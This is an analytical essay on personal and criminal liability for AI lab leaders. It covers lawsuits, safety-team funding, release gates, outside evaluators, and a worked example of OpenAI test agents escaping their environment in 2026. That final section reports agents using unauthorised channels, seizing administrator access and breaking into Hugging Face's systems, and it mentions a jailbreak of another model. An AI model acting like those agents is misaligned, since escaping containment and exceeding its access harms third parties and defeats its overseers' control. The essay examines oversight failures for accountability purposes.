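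Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law either. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. These provisions govern which systems may exist but do not specify a safety organisation that an officer must build.

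A ban makes it easier, in one respect, to hold a leader responsible. Prosecutors would have to show that the system had a forbidden trait, without arguing about what a good safety team looks like or whether a better one would have prevented a disaster. Leaders also usually make the decision to train such a system. But liability would then depend on the list of traits, and Reason objects that the list would cover some of today's AI. An executive whose system had a listed trait would have no defence, even after taking every sensible precaution.

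### Should executives answer personally?

In *If the AI executives are driving drunk* (Resilience, 2026), economist Dean Baker argues that criminal liability is the simplest way to control AI companies. He says the people who run them know their product is dangerous and should face prosecution, and possibly jail, if they fail to control it. He also wants sensible regulation but does not trust the current administration to provide it, so he looks to state prosecutors. His hypothetical cases include an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, and one that destroys a bank's records.

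Baker says the necessary laws already exist. This is partly true of the traffic case, because states punish people who cause death through criminal negligence. But prosecutors have found it hard to use these laws against individuals in large companies. The electricity company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after one of its power lines started California's Camp Fire in 2018. It paid a fine of about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged no executives. Nobody dies in the bank case, so manslaughter laws don't apply and prosecutors would again have to rely on a hacking law that requires intent.

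Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic, xAI, the chip firm Positron AI and the research company Lila. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), he argues for personal accountability in AI from his experience at Nutrafol. The law made him responsible for the safety of products people swallowed, which he says kept him awake at night. His company had a checklist of what to test, he writes, but being personally responsible made him worry about what the checklist missed. He says it also made him more willing to delay a product and more eager to hear about problems early.

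His investments give him an interest in the outcome. Stricter rules might lower the value of his shares, or raise it by winning public trust, as he says happened with supplements. His own experience is the only evidence he offers that liability makes companies safer, and the record from South Korea is much less encouraging.

Tsetis would hold leaders responsible when they release a system they know is seriously dangerous, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems from regulators, but not for every failure. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. Most of this conduct resembles what the judges considered in the Hotel New Japan case.

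He is right that nothing written specifically for frontier AI makes its leaders personally accountable. But he calls the labs' safety frameworks voluntary, and California now requires the largest labs to follow theirs. He also points out that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company have had to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A practical next step could be a similar rule requiring a lab's chief executive to certify before each major release that the lab has kept every promise in its framework. The rule would punish executives who lie about safety without requiring a jury to decide how much safety was enough.

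Ohm sees a place for criminal law but has doubts about relying on it, because legislators wrote the intent requirement for human offenders, and an AI agent can do everything a burglar does without any person intending it. He would rather have Congress make AI developers strictly liable. According to LaCasse, his proposal covers serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyber incidents, and applies to businesses that deploy agents as well as developers. He also wants consumers to be able to sue under the hacking law.

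Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove what went wrong inside a system that even its makers may not fully understand. It also gives labs a financial reason to look for dangers before release, which is the main argument in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A new EU directive moves in this direction by letting people claim compensation for death, injury or property damage from defective software, including AI, without proving fault. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026.

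In both cases the money comes from the company. *The Hammurabi solution to AI* (Carroll, 2026) would also apply strict liability to individuals, modeled on the Babylonian code under which a builder could be put to death if a house he built collapsed on its owner. Strict liability is a poor basis for punishing executives. A builder could inspect his own walls, but the head of a lab with thousands of staff may do everything a careful person would and still be surprised by a model. It makes sense for the company to pay for accidents regardless of fault, because it profits from the activity and can insure against the cost.

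### China and innovation

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were wary of new rules. Joni Ernst acknowledged people's fears about AI but said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind China, and Rick Scott similarly argued that the country must stay competitive. Trump has also urged limited regulation for this reason. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) had earlier opposed two of Hawley's bills, arguing that they would set back American AI and the economy. One of the bills, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers who failed to take reasonable care.

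How much executive liability would hinder innovation depends on what the law requires. If executives could go to prison for any serious harm their models contributed to, many would delay useful products for months, and some talented people would refuse the job. A duty to fund a safety team, run the tests the lab has already promised and pass on alarming results would hinder innovation far less. China also seems unlikely to gain if American labs keep their agents out of other people's computers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly in protest and now runs the AI Futures Project, told the senators that making American labs put less effort into AI that improves itself could slow China's progress too.

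The competition argument is more convincing for models that anyone can download. American prosecutors have little power over the head of a Chinese lab, and anyone can run a downloaded model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. The British security firm Mindgard reportedly got Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons. If strict liability made American models much more expensive, some customers would switch to models like this one, and part of the danger would move beyond the reach of American law. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to choose duties that are cheap for a careful lab to meet, and to apply them to businesses that deploy foreign models in the United States as well as to American developers.

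## Judging leaders' decisions on safety teams, evaluations and release gates

A judge who applied the Japanese tests to the head of an AI lab would look mainly at how the lab's leaders equipped the safety team, how much testing they allowed, and who could stop a release. Much of the public information about these decisions comes from unproven allegations in lawsuits and from former employees whose accounts the companies dispute. This information is more useful for identifying what a prosecutor would have to investigate than for deciding who did anything wrong.

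### What a safety team needs

No law sets how many people a lab's safety team should have. A court could work out a minimum from how much work the tests promised in the lab's own safety framework take. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing one model takes 40 weeks of one person's time and the lab releases a model every eight weeks. Five testers can just keep up. If the chief executive cuts the team to three, they can do only 24 weeks of work between releases, and anyone can calculate that some of the promised tests will not be done.

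The team also needs computing power, because testing a large model means running it many thousands of times. Usually only the top executives can provide it, as with the sprinklers at the Hotel New Japan.

A head of safety also needs authority, since one who can only give advice is hardly better placed than Taiyo's powerless fire manager. He or she should at least be able to halt a test or training run for a few days, without asking anyone, while the executives decide what to do. That could cost a large lab a lot of money. But because a pause is a far smaller step than the shutdown that the courts refused to require of TEPCO, much weaker evidence of danger should be enough to justify it.

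Staff who notice a danger also need to be able to report it to someone other than the manager whose product worries them. At the Karuizawa bus company, the president left the inspectors' complaints to the manager who had caused them.

A refused request for safety resources would be the best evidence against a leader. If the head of safety asked for more testers and explained which tests would be late without them, and the chief executive refused, the prosecution could prove both what was missing and that the chief executive knew. Vacant posts and skipped tests prove what was missing, but not always that the chief executive knew.

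A leader could answer that chips are scarce and every team wants more of them, which is a fair answer to some requests. A team that tests the next model is managing an immediate risk, whereas a team that studies how to control the AI of the 2030s is doing something closer to basic research. That research may be more important in the long run, but a prosecutor could hardly prove that cutting it caused a death this year.

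### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made its best-known promise to a safety team for long-term research of this kind. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over the four years.

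Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. He also complained that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, October 2024). An earlier Fortune article reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI told US senators that summer that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team.

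The promise's wording makes it hard to say who is right. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, and its total has grown enormously since. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it had secured 100 units by then and owed the effort 20 of them over four years, or five a year. If it was using 1,000 units a year by 2026, it could keep the promise with 0.5% of that year's computing.

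A lawyer would therefore have trouble proving that OpenAI broke its word, and even more trouble linking the team's closure to a particular death. The episode is more useful for showing how to write such a promise, which should specify who gets the resources and how much each year, and let an outsider check that they were delivered.

Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Kokotajlo, one of those who had resigned, told the magazine that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. He suspected that many of his colleagues had left because they thought OpenAI was close to building such AI and not ready for it, though he could not speak for all of them.

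Aleksander Mądry ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic dangers, until the company moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the post too. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that several teams now shared the work.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a familiar pattern in the technology industry. A company sets up an idealistic team, executives lose interest and cut its funding, and some members protest in public. The company then breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer gives Meta and Google as earlier examples.

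Spreading safety work across a company can be sensible, because the engineers who build a model are well placed to fix it. But somebody has to revise the safety plan afterwards, which nobody did at the Hotel New Japan. A lab's chief executive should be able to produce a list, made at the time of the reorganisation, of each job the old team did, who does it now and what resources they have. If there is no such list, probably nobody is responsible for some of those jobs, even if the company calls safety "everyone's responsibility".

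### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Employers often keep such details private, which sometimes protects the employee,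 but without them outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a much fuller account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They maintain that they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

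Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice if it is planning something harmful. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and still had it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, which she told the executive about within minutes.

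Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions about the firings on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, but it also deletes evidence that could have cleared an employee who shared no secrets.

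Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this whether it treated the three researchers fairly. A court judging the leaders' safety system would have to decide only whether the remaining staff still had a safe way to raise a danger. OpenAI's best evidence would be a written rule that predated the conduct, and proof that it had punished people outside the safety team for breaking it. The researchers' best point is that the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on that investigation. Both sides could be partly right, because a leader may have good grounds to dismiss someone and still do harm by leaving everyone else unsure what is allowed.

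The risk of silence grows if such disputes keep happening. Early in 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

The law does little to protect people in Korbak's position. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to their superiors, the state attorney general or federal authorities, but it does not cover conversations with a nonprofit evaluator. Staff who talk to one depend on the lab's own rules. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which a chief executive could do in a page or two. After October 2026, no leading lab can claim it was unaware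 of the need for such rules.

### How much time to allow for testing

An adequate evaluation leaves time to run the planned tests, fix the problems they reveal and test again. Probably the most common mistake is to set the launch date first and fit testing into whatever time remains. Leaders also need the complete results, including a list of every test the team skipped. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which described a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formally correct procedures. A summary that lists only the tests a model passed would hide its failures in the same way.

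The best-known claim of rushed testing is in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They say that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. Adam used GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. His parents are also suing Altman, alleging that he brought the launch forward to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI did a week of testing instead of months.

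The parents later changed their accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, as Mashable notes. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they say that Altman "knowingly accelerated" the launch while deliberately bypassing safety protocols, and that unnamed employees overrode advice to delay.

The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in another suit, makes the same claim about the week of testing. It quotes an employee who said that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew the model was safe, and that "We basically failed at the process." The remarks come from a July 2024 Washington Post article, which reported that the tests squeezed into a week were new ones for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety.

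This detail could weaken the Raines' case, because if the rushed tests were about weapons and hacking, several more weeks of them might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would respond to a distressed teenager over months of conversation. The family would have to prove that a proper testing plan included such long conversations. OpenAI has since said that its safeguards may degrade in long interactions, which gives the family some support.

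OpenAI first responded publicly by expressing sympathy and saying it was reviewing the case (Fortune, 2025). In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, it denied causing the death and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which barred anyone under 18 from using it without a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun long before he used it.

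The argument about misuse is a weak answer to the claim about testing, because teenagers ignore terms of use and a careful company would plan for that. The point about earlier suicidal thoughts is stronger, because somebody already at risk might have died whatever the chatbot did.

In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI has instead relied on foreseeability, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under the Japanese test, it would have to foresee only the basic course of events, and a few of a chatbot's many millions of users can be expected to want to hurt themselves or other people. The victims would still have to identify a measure that was reasonable given only that general knowledge. That would be easier to show for testing how the model responds to violent plans than for reading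 everyone's messages.

The Raines' second allegation may be easier to prove than the one about testing. OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. The Raines say that five days before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of forbidden content. A court could judge these decisions without guessing what a longer test might have found, because the safeguard already existed and OpenAI could have kept it. OpenAI could reply that a blunt refusal may make a desperate person feel more alone, which is a serious argument if its staff considered it at the time.

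In California, an officer such as Altman is liable for a wrong he personally directed or took part in, but not merely because he runs the company. This is why the family stresses that he chose the launch date himself. Their claim that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline would count for less against him unless someone had told him about it or he should have made sure such alerts reached a responsible person.

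No court has tested any of this at trial. On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' case with similar ones against OpenAI and put them all on hold until a trial judge took over. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the total as 13, but MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives it as 12. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that the group still included the Raines' case in June.

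On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida is also suing, and its complaint names Altman personally.

### Whether the full test would have found the flaw

A family that proves a lab cut its testing short must also show that the missing tests would have made a difference, which can be hard. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab's full test plan has a 0.60 chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw, a shortened plan has a 0.15 chance, and the full plan catches everything the short one does. The lab runs the short plan, finds nothing and releases the model, and the flaw causes a death.

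It is tempting to say that the full plan would have had a 60% chance of preventing the death. But the short plan missed this flaw, which makes it likelier that the flaw was a hard one to find. Imagine 1,000 labs in the same position. The short plan finds the flaw at 150 of them and misses it at 850. The full plan would find it at 600, and these include the 150, so it would succeed at 450 of the 850 labs where the short plan failed. The chance is therefore:

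(0.60 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

An American civil court decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. If everyone accepts that the lab would have fixed any flaw it found, a 53% chance of finding the flaw is just enough, and the family can win. In a criminal trial, the same figure leaves a 47% chance that the victim would have died anyway, which is a reasonable doubt.

A 1989 Japanese decision gives some idea of how likely it must be that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm before a criminal court will convict. A man had injected a 13-year-old girl with stimulants and left her in a hotel room without medical help. The Supreme Court of Japan upheld his conviction for her death because medical help would have had an eight or nine in ten chance of saving her. For the chance to reach 90% in the testing example, the full plan would have to find about 92%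 of such flaws, since (0.915 − 0.15) / 0.85 = 0.90, and very few evaluations are likely to be that good.

A small change in the assumptions could also defeat the civil case. If there was only a 90% chance that the lab would have repaired the flaw after finding it, the family's figure falls to about 48% (0.53 × 0.9), and the family loses. A chief executive might argue that he would have ignored a bad result and launched on the same day anyway. Courts should reject that argument, because the duty to run the test includes a duty to act on the result.

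With AI, however, a court may not have to rely on estimates like these, because independent testers can run the tests a lab skipped if it has kept the model and the original test plan. Nobody could repeat the Hotel New Japan fire to see whether drills would have worked. If the testers find the flaw in 19 out of 20 attempts, the prosecution's case on this point becomes very strong, whereas the executive has a good defence if they never find it. The testers should not know what went wrong, because that would lead them straight to the flaw. To make these tests possible, the law should require labs to keep every released model and its test plan for several years, and treat deliberate deletion after an accident as a serious offence.

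### Evaluators inside the labs

A lab that tests its own models has a stake in the results. In 2026 the leading labs began to let outsiders work almost as if they were employees. Altman promised this kind of access on 12 September. OpenAI then fired three researchers, who feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to break that promise.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the announced terms, each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.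 It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Evaluators of AI labs are somewhat less independent than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank cannot choose its examiner, negotiate the scope of the examination or end it. An evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill may hesitate to write something that could lead the lab to withdraw access, even if nobody threatens to do so. A court should therefore ask who set the scope, what the lab cut from the report and whether the evaluator could have kept its access after an unfavorable finding.

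METR's first reports from inside Anthropic suggest that the system can nevertheless work. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. If a lab's models improve faster than its leaders believe, the models may gain a dangerous ability before the safeguards are ready.

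However, readers cannot fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and an evaluator with access can judge it better than the public can. But letting the lab decide what is too dangerous to publish works only while the lab is honest about the danger.

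An understated report is not in itself negligent. Measuring how much AI speeds up research is new and difficult, and experts may disagree about the same data. A prosecutor would need to know what figures the company had in August, who wrote the summary, and whether anyone removed a less favourable version. Anthropic's leaders could also point out that they invited the people who found the fault. On 10 November the company announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress set in its own safety policy, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

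From November, the lab's leaders cannot rely on the August report alone. METR's criticism is a direct warning about their own operation, as the fire authority's notices were for the Hotel New Japan. Their response to it will matter more than the original mistake.

### Who can say no to a release

A release gate needs conditions that the lab wrote before it saw the test results, and someone with the power to refuse, preferably a person whose bonus does not depend on the launch. At OpenAI, Altman makes the final decision as chief executive. At first he also led the Safety and Security Committee, which the company created weeks after breaking up the Superalignment team (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). He stepped down from it that September, when it became a board committee with the power to delay a release. This was a real improvement, because the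 chief executive was no longer checking his own decisions.

Kierans and colleagues give another reason for the gate to cover internal use: labs may run their most advanced systems in-house for long periods, out of regulators' sight, to speed up their own research. They also recommend that developers record their risk trade-offs and the reasons for them. Such a record helps careful leaders most, because it shows what they knew when they made the decision rather than what everyone learned after an accident.

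A lab might lack a real release gate if it relaxed a condition after a model failed it, or approved a release after announcing the launch date. A lab whose gate has never blocked a release may just have built safe models, but its chief executive should still be able to name at least one model that the lab delayed or changed because of a test.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because it judged the model to be much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Sceptics suspected that the company was exaggerating for publicity. The research group Epoch AI concluded in June that the jump in the ability to exploit flaws was real, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them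 was unclear. By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, and released both. In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Models rated "High", a lower level, need strong enough safeguards before release, while those rated "Critical" also need them during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

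The framework therefore allowed OpenAI to release such a model if its safeguards met the written standard for Critical models. A court would need the version in force on the release date, that standard, the evidence that the safeguards met it, and the name of whoever signed. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026 that both models had broken into its hardest practice network without help. This supports the rating, but the institute had switched off the safeguards and the network had no defenders, so the result cannot show whether the release was careless.

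Anthropic restricted its model for about two months and then sold a similar one with safeguards, and OpenAI also had to have safeguards, so it would be too simple to call one company careful and the other reckless. Still, the Nagano court judged the bus company by what its competitors managed to do, and Anthropic's decision shows that a lab can give defenders a head start and stay in business. If another lab skips this step with an equally large jump in ability, its leaders should be able to explain why. They might have a good reason, such as that attackers already had comparable tools.

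### When a rival releases first

OpenAI wrote a version of that answer into its April 2025 framework. If another leading developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor's conduct already posed a serious risk and Anthropic would add little to it.

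The clause makes some sense, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a strict safeguard may protect nobody and just send customers to the less careful company. But it ties a lab's standard to the worst of its competitors. When a rival blocks nothing, almost any safeguard is "more protective". The only remaining constraint is then the judgement about overall risk, which is made by the same lab that wants to launch. The clause also weakens California's law, because a lab that relaxes its safeguards under such a provision is still following its published framework.

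A chief executive who relied on the clause after a death would probably argue that the killer could have used the rival's model instead. A criminal court should be slow to accept this. The president of the Karuizawa bus company could not have escaped conviction by showing that another firm would have sent an equally unready driver. The argument deserves more weight if, before acting, the lab checked what the rival's model could do, and a dated assessment would be good evidence that it had. A chief executive who dropped a safeguard the morning after a competitor's launch, with no assessment, would have a much weaker argument.

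## Worked example: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody died or was injured, so no court could convict an executive of management negligence, even under Japanese law. The incident is still useful for practising the five questions because OpenAI has published a dated account of what its staff noticed and decided in the weeks before.

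### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

The agents were taking tests of hacking ability, which OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI switches off some safeguards during these tests so that it can measure a model's full hacking ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion.

OpenAI set out the following dates in a technical report on 26 August.

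| Date (2026) | What happened | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | 45 before |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that stopping it was not required | 13 before |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | 5 before |
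| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests after making repairs | 3 before |
| 10–13 July | Agents intruded into Hugging Face's systems | – |
| 19–20 July | After a third alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and realised that its agents were probably responsible | 9–10 after |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family | 13 after |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model | 15 after |
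| 29 July | Staff found and shut down one more version from the same family | 19 after |

OpenAI dates the first break-in to Hugging Face's main systems to 11 July, which would add a day to each of the warning periods.

A court could fairly expect only what a company had time to do in each period. In 45 days a company could have extended its monitoring to these tests. In 13 days it could at least have stopped the run and found out what the agents were doing. By 7 July, the only precaution it could be certain of taking in time was to leave the tests switched off.

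The warnings went to different people. On 27 June, the responders worked out that agents were exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the 5 July alert did not know about this channel or understand why it mattered. By then, some of their colleagues had known about it for eight days, and others for almost six weeks.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe.

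### Rogue agents or poor management

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents "rogue". They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that the incident was a conventional failure of safeguards and management. They count 64 days from the first sign to the last shutdown. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved may end up helping the company defend itself.

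Nguyen and colleagues' timeline is in places harsher than the evidence supports. They describe the June alert as "overridden", but staff investigated it before making what turned out to be a bad decision. Under the same date, they mention roughly 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages. Those figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) and are based on messages sent between 8 and 13 July, so nobody could have seen activity on that scale in June. Nguyen and colleagues also stress that OpenAI did not shut down the research models until 23 July, without mentioning that it had stopped the hacking tests by 20 July.

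OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes the models' behavior more. It describes their actions as misaligned with the tasks OpenAI had set, and traces them partly to training that had rewarded similar shortcuts. OpenAI also admits that it had not applied its customer safeguards to all its internal tests, and that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings contributed to the incident. Since then the company has isolated its test environments more strictly, extended its monitoring and begun to write clearer rules about who can stop a test.

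OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in this summary, published the same day, it writes that they "should have". A lawyer suing the company would quote the summary. But OpenAI made both statements in hindsight, as it points out, so neither proves what a careful person would have done in June.

Both explanations can be true in a case of management negligence. The president of the Hotel New Japan was guilty even though a guest had started the fire. Similarly, OpenAI's leaders could have failed to prepare for their agents' misbehavior even if the company is completely right about what caused it. Nguyen and colleagues are therefore right about where an investigation should begin.

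The independent investigation does not settle the question. Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved and reasoned. The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The events in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. Nguyen and colleagues add that the three did not assess how effective the safeguards were. The three investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

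OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, which states that, except where noted, no redaction affected anything important to its conclusions. The report also acknowledges that its writers did not want to discourage labs from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing. They stand by their findings, which are about the agents. Information about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, which matter most for judging the managers, still comes from OpenAI's own account.

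### Who had the duty

A Japanese court would begin with OpenAI's responsibility for containing its own tests, and then look for the people with real power over those tests. The duty to set up a safety system would most obviously fall on Sam Altman, the chief executive, because he can decide how much money and computing power goes to monitoring. Someone lower down would normally have the duty to respond to a particular alert.

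OpenAI has not said publicly who that was. According to its report, the on-call staff "advised" that stopping the run was not required, but it is unclear whom they advised and whether they could have stopped the run themselves. OpenAI also has not named the person who approved the restart on 7 July. In its plan of action, it promises to "clarify decision rights" over pausing and restarting tests. This suggests that the rules were unclear before, though it does not prove that nobody had the authority.

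The on-call staff would be a poor choice of defendants if they could only give advice, for much the same reason as the Taiyo store's maintenance worker. Their decision would deserve closer examination if they had the power to stop the run, but a court would still have to ask whether anyone had trained them to recognise this kind of danger.

OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety practices. When Delaware accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, one of the terms was that, within a year, the committee's chair would not also sit on the board of the for-profit company (WGMD, *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*). That makes the committee more independent, but its best-known power is to delay a release, and OpenAI was not planning to release this model. It is not publicly known whether the committee could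 have stopped an internal test, or knew of any reason to.

The public record contains the least information about the senior executives. OpenAI says its teams reported regularly to executive leadership throughout the response, which began after the alert of 19 July. It has not said what Altman or other senior executives had heard before then. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions at an event on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating.

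### What system OpenAI needed

OpenAI can argue that it broke no specific rule about internal tests. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the United States has no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents. Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. JR West's presidents benefited from a similar lack of rules, but in the Sennichi case the Supreme Court of Japan expected every practicable measure, whether or not a regulation required it.

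A comparison with competitors may also help OpenAI. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, in the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. If several leading labs had the same weakness, OpenAI's precautions may have been normal for the industry.

OpenAI's practice elsewhere in the company is a better standard. Before the incident, it used automated monitors to read the models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these hacking tests. A test of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off surely needed at least as much supervision as ordinary coding. Because OpenAI already had the tool, its leaders would find it hard to argue that monitoring was impractical, although they could still argue that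 computing power was scarce or that other work seemed more urgent.

Monitoring would also have needed a rule for responding to alerts. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the responders found that the alert was genuine but let the test continue. Under the new rules, they would have been expected to pause it if the alert was classed among the most severe.

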